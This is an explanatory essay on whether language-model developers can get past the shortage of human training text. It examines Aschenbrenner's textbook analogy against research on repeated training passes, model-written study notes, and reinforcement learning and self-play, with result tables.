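# Aschenbrenner's math textbook analogy and the data wall

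## The data wall and Aschenbrenner's textbook argument

The data wall is the point at which developers of large language models run out of new human-written text worth training on. These models have improved largely because developers built bigger ones and trained them on more text, so a shortage could slow further progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team (its group for controlling AI systems smarter than people), published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he forecast that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, which was his test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said the data wall was one thing that could upset the forecast, but argued that developers would probably get past it. He supported this mainly by comparing a model in training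 to a student with a mathematics textbook.

### Why text runs short

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through a vast body of text and predicts each next token. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into a usable assistant and improve particular skills.

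For a fixed amount of computing, a developer gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens per weight, so bigger models need more text. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. If both rise in step, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Aschenbrenner thought a further hundredfold increase in compute was very likely by the end of 2027.

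There was no obvious source for that text. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, held more than 100 trillion, but a lot of that was spam and duplication, and fairly simple deduplication left about 30 trillion. He concluded that Llama 3 was "already" using "basically all the data", though it had used only about half of the deduplicated total. Public GitHub repositories held even less, a few trillion tokens of code. Developers could train on the same text repeatedly, but he cited research finding that this stopped helping after about 16 passes.

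In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated a larger stock. They put it at about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their figure covers public text in general, whereas Aschenbrenner's covered one archive. It also allows for several passes over the same text, which alone enlarges the effective stock two- to fivefold. They gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers would have used all of it, and 2028 as the likely year if developers kept to the most compute-efficient ratio of text to weights.

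Many developers exceed the compute-efficient ratio of training text to model size because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about ten times the compute-efficient amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text would last until 2027 if developers generally exceeded the ratio fivefold, and only until 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

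Epoch AI has kept roughly to these dates. In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, it judged that the largest training runs could use up public human text before 2030, and found that the datasets behind leading models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Counting from Llama 3 at that pace, the unused half of Aschenbrenner's 30 trillion tokens would have lasted about eight months, and Epoch AI's 300 trillion about three years, into 2027. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of the report, also says the supply is sufficient until at least 2027. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cited the range of 2026 to 2032, and noted that some leading researchers believe the good text has already run out. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models.

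In 2022, Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised that forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated sources such as books and papers, and that models could train on the same dataset several times without much loss. Progress also wouldn't stop as soon as the supply of new text ran out. Developers could still enlarge their models, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computing before the gains levelled off.

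### The textbook passage

Aschenbrenner wrote that without a new way around the data shortage, "we'd plateau" however much money went into computing. He believed one would emerge, partly because people in the industry were confident and partly because of what he called a strong intuitive case, which starts from how a person learns from "a really dense math textbook".

Aschenbrenner argued that a model in pretraining in effect skims a math textbook very fast, with little thought going into any of the words. A person reads a couple of pages slowly, thinks them over in an inner monologue, discusses them with a few study partners, and then reads another page or two. The person also tries practice problems, fails, tries a different approach, gets feedback, and keeps going until an answer is right and the material "clicks". Aschenbrenner added that people wouldn't learn much from such a book either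 if they could only skim it once.

So the fault may lie in the way models read, and developers may be able to give them some of what the student does. In his account, many laboratories were already attempting this with three families of methods:

- synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes, often by reworking human text;
- self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself or by setting itself tasks;
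- reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Aschenbrenner qualified the comparison in two footnotes. In footnote 23, he warned that repeatedly rereading the same textbook might lead to memorization without understanding. He was therefore recommending that the student do something with the text beyond rereading it.

In footnote 24, Aschenbrenner writes that a model can already learn well from a textbook in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from teaching materials it was given this way. But in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the model loses what it learned when the prompt is gone. People turn short-term learning into long-term skill through practice, and models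 had no equivalent way to move what they learned in the prompt "back to the weights". Aschenbrenner saw synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning as attempts to supply one.

He was also optimistic because the simple method had worked so well that nobody had tried hard to find a more efficient one. Now that data was becoming a constraint, he expected laboratories to spend billions of dollars and assign their best people to the problem. He argued that deep learning had got past every supposed wall of the previous decade, usually when some version of the obvious idea worked after many failed projects. He pointed to AlphaGo, which started from human games and became superhuman at Go by playing itself. He thought success might even push progress above the trend, because so much of the web is junk and a model that used the same amount of computing on excellent material could be far more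 capable.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The industry insider Aschenbrenner quoted was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed that data would not be a blocker, but a chief executive who needs investors is unlikely to guess otherwise. The prediction about money is stronger, and Villalobos and colleagues also made it: as text grows scarce relative to computing, it becomes worthwhile to spend more on using text well. Aschenbrenner also wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter about as much as the internet has, but would fall short of AGI.

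### A critic's reply

Two months later, Trent Kannegieter (2024) discussed this part of the essay in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published online in Lawfare. He acknowledged that Aschenbrenner had raised the data problem but did not think he had answered it. He described Aschenbrenner's appeals to insiders' confidence, future methods and deep learning's record as "just faith that researchers will find a solution".

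That is a fair comment on those reasons, since none of them describes a method. The textbook comparison is a little more useful because it identifies specific things a student does that are missing from a pretraining run. Researchers can add them one at a time and measure the effect.

Kannegieter also rejected the comparison, arguing that slow reading and an inner monologue would help only a learner with an internal picture of the world, and that language models had no such picture and could not reason. This argument has held up poorly. Stanford HAI listed several models with scores above 90% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school competition whose problems take many steps to solve. Kannegieter's objection to synthetic data has held up better. A developer who wants a model to write its own training text has to decide what it should write and needs some way to check whether the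 result matches the world. Kannegieter saw all of this as a reason to doubt the date of 2027, not as a permanent barrier.

### What the student's example can prove

A student who masters a subject from one book shows that the book contains enough for some learner to master it, but not that a network trained by gradient descent could do so. An inner monologue may help a person because of how human memory works, and a network may not gain anything from imitating it.

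Footnote 24 is better evidence on this point than the student analogy. If a model can learn a language from a book in its prompt, the network can already extract much of the information in the book but lacks a way to retain it. That looks like a narrower problem than inventing a new kind of learner, though it may still be hard.

Anyone who can follow a dense mathematics textbook has already had many years of schooling. A model is prepared too, since pretraining takes it through far more text than any student will ever read. The fair comparison is therefore between a student and an already trained model, each reading a new book.

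The textbook's author also wrote the exercises, chose their order and often printed the answers at the back, and study partners catch some of the remaining mistakes. Aschenbrenner mentions this only briefly ("Get some feedback"), but most of the practice depends on it. A calculation is right or wrong, but much of what people write, such as an essay on the causes of a war, comes with no exercises or answer key.

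The passage also combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a model could learn more from the text it already has, and the other is that it could create more text to learn from. Aschenbrenner used "sample efficiency" for the general aim of learning more from limited data. Two terms are clearer: data efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of human-written data, and sample efficiency, which is how much it learns per example or attempt, including machine-generated ones. Many researchers use "sample efficiency" for both, which makes their results easy to misread.

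A method can have high data efficiency and low sample efficiency. Epoch AI cites an estimate for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning. By that estimate, the training used tens of millions of tokens of human-written material, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own. R1 therefore needed very little human text but a great deal of practice, roughly 100,000 generated tokens for every human one, whereas a student may need a chapter and a few dozen problems. Developers need only data efficiency and enough computing power to get past the data wall, but a model would also need sample efficiency to learn as the student does.

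Synthetic data also varies in whether it adds new information. Notes that a model writes about a page can arrange the content more usefully, but they contain only information already in the page or the model. A graded attempt at a problem adds the grade, which is information the model did not have.

### Self-testing against rereading

Psychologists have tested part of the human side of the comparison. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about either the sun or sea otters. Some students read it for four five-minute periods. Others read it for three periods and then took a test, writing down everything they could remember on a blank sheet. The rest read it for one period and took three such tests. The students got no feedback on these tests. Half of each group took a final recall test after five minutes and the other half after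 a week.

| Study method | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading periods, one test | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading period, three tests | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

After a week, the students who had mostly tested themselves remembered 50% more than the rereaders, though they had read the passage only about a quarter as many times. The rereaders recalled more only on the test given after five minutes, and they had been the most confident that they would remember the passage. In the terms above, self-testing made the students more data-efficient, because they retained more of the same text and the only extra material was what they wrote themselves.

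Some of the difference could come from time, since each test lasted ten minutes and each reading period lasted five. But Roediger and Karpicke also ran an experiment with equal seven-minute periods, in which students either read a passage twice or read it once and took one test. After a week, students still recalled more of the tested material, 56% compared with 42%.

This partly supports Aschenbrenner's suspicion of rereading. Roediger and Karpicke counted the ideas students could recall but did not measure understanding, which was the subject of footnote 23. Their passages were also under 300 words and covered general science rather than dense mathematics.

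Pretraining is also closer to a continuous test with answers than to rereading, since the model has to predict every token and is corrected each time. The likeness is only partial, because the model can see the preceding text when it makes each prediction, while the students had a blank sheet. Still, pretraining involves more than "skim" suggests, and a habit that helps a student who would otherwise just reread may help a model less.

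## Slow reading: repetition, added reasoning and self-written notes

A student who reads slowly puts more effort into the same pages. Similarly, a developer can use more compute on the same human text by training the model on it repeatedly, adding written reasoning to it, or having a model write study notes about it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on small models.

### Rereading

An epoch is one full pass over a training dataset. Aschenbrenner claimed that repetition stops helping after about 16 epochs. His source was *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), but they described a gradual decline. Training on repeated text for up to 4 epochs was almost as good as training on new text. After that the returns fell quickly, and by 40 epochs they considered further repetition worthless.

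They summarized this in a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth. If a model reads U tokens E times, the equivalent amount of new text is

U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

where R, which they estimated at about 15, sets how slowly repeats lose their value. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 epochs about 10.5 times and 40 epochs about 15 times. As Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, the total can never exceed 1 + R times the original, which here is 16. A seventeenth pass would still be worth about a third of a pass over new text, so the essay made the limit sound more abrupt than it was.

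The formula also leaves out the harm that extra passes can do. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model could get from only 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing. They measured this by validation loss, a model's prediction error on text outside its training set (lower is better). With ordinary settings, a model with 300 million weights eventually got worse with more passes because it was fitting the details of its training text too closely. This is close to the danger in Aschenbrenner's footnote 23. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

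Much stronger weight decay did solve it. Weight decay is a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, which discourages memorization. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and at that value larger models were reliably better. They still did best with only 8 or 16 epochs.

Kim and colleagues got a further gain from ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so each may pick up different patterns. The best ensemble they trained had five models of 1.4 billion weights each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. By extrapolation, they estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 with infinitely many, infinitely large models.

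An ensemble is like a class whose members each read the book alone and then vote, rather than one slow reader. But Kim and colleagues transferred much of an ensemble's gain to a single model through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. An ensemble of eight models generated new text, and a single model the size of one member trained on both that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

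Their test on mathematics shows how little of this came from rereading itself. They continued the pretraining of a small Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged its scores on three benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| The same, updating the weights after smaller batches of text | 34.5% |
| The same, with repeated epochs | 35.8% |
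| The same, as an ensemble of eight models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble did slightly better than a model given about 18 times as much text, but repeated epochs contributed only 1.3 of the 10 points it gained.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, improved on strong weight decay alone by also having models predict each next token from a copy of the text with random tokens blanked out. This made it harder for the models to rely on memorized details, and helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Prabhudesai and colleagues had earlier found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in blanks rather than by predicting text from left to right, got more out of repeated text than ordinary models did. Xu and colleagues found that the two kinds performed about equally when both were trained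 with strong weight decay, so most of the apparent weakness of ordinary models had come from their training settings.

Slowrun, a public contest to train the best possible model on 100 million tokens with no limit on computing, has produced a larger gain in data efficiency for training from scratch. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports an ensemble that matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text. The ensemble had 18 billion weights in total, about 3,600 times what the compute-efficient ratio would suggest for so little text. Keeping the same proportions with the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 would require 2,700 trillion weights, far more than developers could train. Ordinary pretraining clearly leaves much of the information in its text unused, but at full scale developers could apply this method only in part.

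### Thinking while reading

The student in Aschenbrenner's analogy also has an inner monologue. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) gave models a written substitute for that monologue. They started from the idea that a published text leaves out much of the thinking behind it, which a human reader fills in.

They cut each document into pieces. For each piece, they showed a helper model the piece and the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from the earlier text to the piece. They put this rationale in front of the piece, between special markers, and trained a student model to predict the whole sequence. In one example, a web page about a statistical method includes the instruction to first shift the data so that its average is zero, but not the reason. The rationale adds that otherwise the measured spread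 would partly depend on the average. In about half the training examples, the rationale came after the piece instead, so the student also learned to write rationales.

The student had 1.1 billion weights, and the helper was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After further pretraining on mathematical web pages with reasoning inserted, the student solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. A second student, trained on the same amount of plain text, solved 5.7%, and a third, trained on pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning, solved 19.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from spelling out the steps, and a smaller part from keeping the original text and placing the reasoning inside it.

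In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on general web text. They again used 200 million tokens and a student with 300 million weights, already trained with strong weight decay. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 32 additions for each document. The researchers trained the student on a mixture of these additions and the original documents, then tested it on ordinary web text.

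| What the helper wrote | How the student saw it | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 32 rewrites in the style of Wikipedia | As separate documents | 1.48 times |
| 32 rewrites in the style of Wikipedia | Joined into one long document, with the original last | 1.64 times |
| 32 rationales | Inserted between pieces of the original | 1.80 times |

An average document had about 1,200 tokens, and its 32 rationales came to about 13,600. The student model trained on roughly eleven tokens of commentary for each token of human text, and gained as much as it would have from 80% more human text. The gain from separate rewrites had almost levelled off by 32 per document, while the gain from the two kinds of long document (the "megadocs" of the title) was still growing.

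The long documents helped partly because the student could reread the original text 32 times before overfitting, compared with 16 times for separate rewrites, and could train for about five times as many steps overall. When the researchers held the training settings fixed, the long documents kept a small advantage, but it no longer grew with the number of additions. The benefits of long documents also added to those of ensembles.

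### How much the student borrows from its helper

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote the rewrites and rationales, had been trained on trillions of tokens, while the student model had been trained on 200 million. The generated text could pass on knowledge from Llama's training data, in which case the student would be learning indirectly from much more human text than the experiment counted. Developers at the data wall would have no model trained on more text than their own to generate such material.

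Kim and colleagues (2026) replied that a student with 1.5 billion weights gained more from the same helper than the smaller student did. They would have expected it to gain less if the benefit depended on the gap between student and helper. They also cited related work in which replacing the 8-billion-weight helper with one of 70 billion weights added little. In the same work, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct repeatedly on 1.3 million tokens of articles and stories raised its accuracy on questions about them by at most 3.5 percentage points, while training it on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites raised accuracy by 16.6 points.

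The argument from larger student models is weak, because both students were trained on the same small amount of text and a larger one might simply learn more from the helper model. The self-teaching result is much better evidence because it involved no outside helper. It also matches the fair comparison for Aschenbrenner's argument, which is an already trained model reading a new book. But that result concerns rewrites, and Kim and colleagues were more worried about borrowing from a helper when the added text was rationales. The best evidence on rationales comes from Ruan and colleagues, whose small model improved over three rounds of training on rationales it had written itself, after a little initial help.

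Neither result shows that a model trained from scratch on limited text could write useful material for itself. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), comes closer. Yang trained a model to learn how related documents in its training data are connected, then used it to write new documents. Yang found that pretraining on these improved the model without help from any ready-made assistant. Borrowing may well inflate the figure of 1.80, but it is unlikely to explain all the gains from this kind of training.

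### Studying one small collection

Aschenbrenner's analogy uses a single textbook. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) set up a similar task with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. They wanted Llama 3 8B to answer multiple-choice questions about these texts from memory.

Training on the documents themselves made the model slightly worse. Yang and colleagues then tried a method called EntiGraph, which they compared to a student writing varied notes on a linear algebra textbook. GPT-4 listed the main people, places and concepts in each document and wrote a passage about how each pair or group of three was related. This expanded the collection to 455 million tokens. Training on this larger collection raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. The unmodified model reached 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt,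 so training on the notes gave about 80% of the improvement that search did.

Yang and colleagues think EntiGraph helps by rearranging the facts in the documents. A book may link A to B in one chapter and B to C in another, and a model trained on the book may learn both links without connecting A to C. A note about A and C makes the connection explicit. In their mathematical model, accuracy stops rising once the notes cover everything a reader could deduce from the source.

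In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let a model choose how to study. The model proposed strategies for each document, such as putting events on a timeline, quizzing itself or linking a new fact to something familiar. It then applied each strategy separately to produce training text. Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on two sets of questions, one about obscure facts in Wikipedia (a subset of the SimpleQA benchmark) and one about companies' financial reports. Each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words.

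| What Llama 3.1 8B trained on | Wikipedia facts | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7% | 6% |
| The documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading | 63% | 27% |
| Active Reading, knowing the type of test | 66% | 25% |
| Nothing further, but with the documents in the prompt | 66% | 44% |

For isolated facts, the model answered as well after study as it did with the right page available. Study worked much less well on the financial reports, where many questions require reasoning with the facts as well as recalling them. This is a reason to be cautious about the textbook analogy, since a mathematics student has to use the material. Lin and colleagues also found that the model recalled fewer of the tested facts as they added more documents to study. They overcame this by using larger weight updates and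 a larger share of ordinary pretraining text.

### Karpathy's objection

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubted in an October 2025 interview that this kind of study could go very far. He argued that if a model reads a book and writes down its thoughts, each attempt may look fine, but the attempts will be too similar, and a model trained on many of them will get worse. In the extreme case, known as model collapse, models trained on model-written text lose the variety of human writing and deteriorate.

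The experiments support part of this. Paraphrases soon stopped helping in both the EntiGraph and Active Reading tests, and Lin and colleagues thought this was probably because a model can reword a document in only so many ways. But both methods kept improving over the range tested because they made the model write about different things. EntiGraph worked through combinations of topics, and Active Reading prompted the model for new strategies for each document.

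Mixing in the original text also protects against collapse. In 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues had a model write text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model was better than the one that wrote the text. In the megadoc experiments, with two rewrites per document joined together, validation loss fell from 3.55 to 3.52 when the student model trained only on the rewrites, and to 3.46 when it also trained on the originals.

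So a model can learn from its own notes if something keeps them varied and tied to the source. But these experiments involved only one or a few rounds of note-writing, and a model that studied its own notes for hundreds of rounds might still run into the sameness Karpathy described.

### From the prompt to the weights

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) used Kalamang, the language in Aschenbrenner's footnote 24, to test a way of keeping what a model learns from its prompt.

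When a model processes a prompt, it builds a cache of numbers that it uses while writing its answer. The cache for a long book takes a lot of memory. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a much smaller cache, which they called a cartridge, to do the same job. They gave Llama 8B short sections of a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook and had it write questions about each section and answer them. Then, in another use of distillation, they adjusted the cartridge until the model, using it in place of the section, predicted nearly the same answers as it had with the section in its prompt.

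The book was almost four times too long for the model's prompt. But with the cartridge, the model translated about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version in its prompt that people had cut down to the material relevant to translation. Self-questioning was essential. In a test on financial documents, a cartridge trained only to predict the text could reproduce it almost perfectly but was poor at answering other questions about it, which is the memorization without understanding that Aschenbrenner feared from rereading.

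Eyuboglu and colleagues, however, trained only the cache, which someone has to load whenever the model needs it, so cartridges do not put the knowledge "back to the weights". A cartridge is closer to an excellent set of notes than to a subject the student has learned. They had a practical reason to prefer it. When they stored the material in a small add-on to the weights instead, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as they made the add-on larger, while a cartridge of similar size lowered the score by less than half a point.

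Changing the weights repeatedly makes such losses harder to avoid. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model twenty invented facts one after another. The model then correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if each lesson had only repeated the fact, and 46% if each had used varied examples.

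## Practice problems: reinforcement learning and self-play

In Aschenbrenner's analogy, the student works through practice problems after reading the textbook. The closest equivalent for a language model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker grades the model's attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### Eight attempts at an algebra problem

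In one problem from a public training set, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet of sail, and the solver must find the speed that would put 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The constant of proportionality is 1/256, so the cube of the speed is 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7 miles per hour.

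Suppose a model makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, and two of them reach the right answer. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1, then scores each attempt against the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the mark for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of all eight marks. Researchers call A_i the advantage. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. Yang, Fu and colleagues explain in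 their survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), that comparing attempts with each other removes the need to train a second model to estimate how well each attempt should do.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
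| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the marks. A problem is therefore useful only while the model solves it some of the time. A student who fails eight times can go back to the chapter or ask a friend, but GRPO has no such step.

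The marks are also crude, because a lucky guess earns credit for every line of bad reasoning that led to it, and a slip in the last line takes credit away from every sound line before it. A model needs many attempts before these errors average out.

### Two million attempts at one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few training problems a model needs. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. It solved 36.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, before GRPO training and 73.6% after GRPO training on 1,209 problems. Training on a single geometry problem, about a line crossing a circle, also raised its score to 73.6%, and training on the sail problem alone raised it to 72.8%.

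At each training step, the researchers gave the model 128 copies of the one problem and sampled eight attempts at each copy, for a total of 1,024 attempts. The geometry run reached its best average score after 2,000 steps, or about 2 million attempts at that problem. The run with 1,209 problems peaked after 1,560 steps, or 1.6 million attempts, which is about 1,300 per problem. Using one problem cut the human-written material by a factor of more than a thousand but did not reduce the total number of attempts, which makes it an extreme case of high data efficiency with low sample efficiency.

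Before step 100, the model was already getting its one problem right nearly every time, so the advantages should have fallen to zero. But the training also included a term that rewards varied output, so the model still made occasional mistakes, and a single wrong answer in a group of attempts has a large negative advantage. In the geometry run, the average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in the sail run, the model's written reasoning on the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its reasoning on the test problems was still readable.

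### What one problem can teach

One problem about a circle contains very little mathematics, so most of the ability that appeared after training must have come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion, and their experiments support it.

In one of these, they removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the term for varied output. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4%, a gain of 27.4 points. In another, they rewarded any answer the marking program could find, right or wrong, and the model reached about 65%. Before training, only 60% of its MATH500 responses had put the final answer in the required box, and about 40% had ended up repeating themselves. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to finish an answer and format it correctly. Rewarding correct answers added another 7 to 9 points.

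Models that had already learned to present their answers gained much less. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model rose only from 73.4% to 74.6% after training on the sail problem. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on one carefully chosen problem, and its average on four benchmarks rose from 53.2% to 54.2%. A randomly chosen problem added less than 0.1 points.

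Cui and colleagues also think that training of this kind recovers abilities a model already has. Without changing the weights, they showed the model one correct and one incorrect attempt at a problem and asked it to combine them. It produced a correct solution in 272 of 621 tries. Having a correct attempt to copy makes this weaker evidence, but they report that combining two failed attempts also sometimes worked. Wang and colleagues cite a more direct test by other researchers, in which a model and its reinforcement-trained version both got many attempts at each problem, and the original eventually solved more problems.

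The comparison with a student still holds, since exercises at the end of a chapter mostly help the student use what they have read. But if practice mainly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, the data wall limits practice too, because a model with less to read will have less to draw out. These were short runs on small models, often with a single problem, so they do not show how much a large model could learn from long practice on many varied problems.

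### Writing the exercises

Long practice of that kind needs many problems with answers, which a textbook's author provides for the student. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had a model write its own problems from passages in 20,000 web documents on mathematics and general subjects, at most about 120 million tokens in all. In one role, the model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it. In the other, it tries to answer the question without seeing the passage, and a program checks its answer against the recorded one.

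The model's reward for writing a question is highest, at 1, when four of eight attempts to answer it succeed. The reward falls to 0.82 when two succeed and to 0.04 when all or none do. This keeps the questions close to the difficulty at which GRPO-style training works best. Early in training, the model read a passage about the solar system and asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later, given the same passage, it described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star was, which takes several steps of proportional reasoning.

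Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with R-Zero, an earlier method in which a model makes up problems without documents. They also compared it with practice on questions from a larger model that did not adapt to the learner. The scores are averages over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Larger question writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
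| Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 46.3% | 45.6% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 28.2% | 32.4% |

SPICE raised the four averages by 5.7 to 11.9 points. In a separate comparison, the score was 43.9% when SPICE used documents and 40.7% when it didn't. The documents helped, but much of the benefit of practice remained without them.

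In many experiments with rewritten text, a small model may simply be learning from a bigger one. Here, though, the model did better with its own questions than with those of a model several times its size, probably because its own questions grew harder as it improved. However, nobody checks that the recorded answers are right. An answer copied from a passage is probably right, but one that the model worked out in several steps may be wrong.

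### Try, fail, reflect and retry

Ordinary GRPO training discards each attempt after one update, whereas a student would remember making the same mistake last week. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of memory to training.

Their loop has four steps:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and an automatic check marks them.
2. The model compares its successes with its failures and writes notes on which strategies worked and which mistakes to avoid. From time to time, it also summarizes the notes on groups of similar problems.
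3. A copy of the model receives the notes in its prompt and goes through the original attempts token by token, predicting what should come next.
4. Training adjusts the model, which does not see the notes, to make the same predictions as the copy that does.

The last step is distillation, which is directly relevant to Aschenbrenner's footnote 24. The copy learns from material in its prompt, and training moves what it has learned into the weights, so the finished model no longer needs that material. Distillation also provides guidance on each token of an attempt, whereas GRPO provides a single score for the whole attempt.

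The researchers tested two models on multiple-choice science questions and on programming tasks. They compared their method with GRPO and with SDPO, a similar distillation method in which the copy sees only feedback or a successful attempt from the current round.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, science | Qwen3-8B, programming | OLMo3-7B, science | OLMo3-7B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 27.1% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
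| GRPO | 69.4% | 41.2% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| SDPO | 74.4% | 47.9% | 69.5% | 45.0% |
| Procedural Memory Distillation | 77.2% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 51.1% |

SDPO alone produced most of the full method's improvement over GRPO, so the detailed guidance mattered more than the long memory. Memory helped most in programming. When Qwen3-8B's notes were deleted after each update, it scored 48.1% on programming, barely better than with SDPO, and 75.7% on science, about halfway between SDPO and the full method.

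The notes also had to change as the model improved. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a fixed set of notes that it had written before training, it scored only 65.0% on science, below even GRPO. Notes based on the model's early mistakes apparently hinder it once it has improved. All these runs reused a fixed set of problems, and each relied on an answer key or program tests.

### AlphaGo and problems without a referee

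Aschenbrenner cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a precedent for learning by practice. AlphaGo first trained on records of human games, which he compared to pretraining, and then played millions of games against itself. He thought that finding an equivalent of this self-play for language models was key to getting past the data wall.

Go makes self-play unusually easy. The rules determine who won any finished game, so the program never needs a human to judge its games, even when it plays better than any human could. Generating new games to learn from takes only computing power. The opponent is also always about as strong as the player, which produces the even mix of wins and losses that SPICE uses a special reward to encourage.

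Mathematics problems with definite answers and programs with tests come closest to this. Most writing does not, because a question such as what caused a war has many good answers. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes several substitutes for an automatic check:

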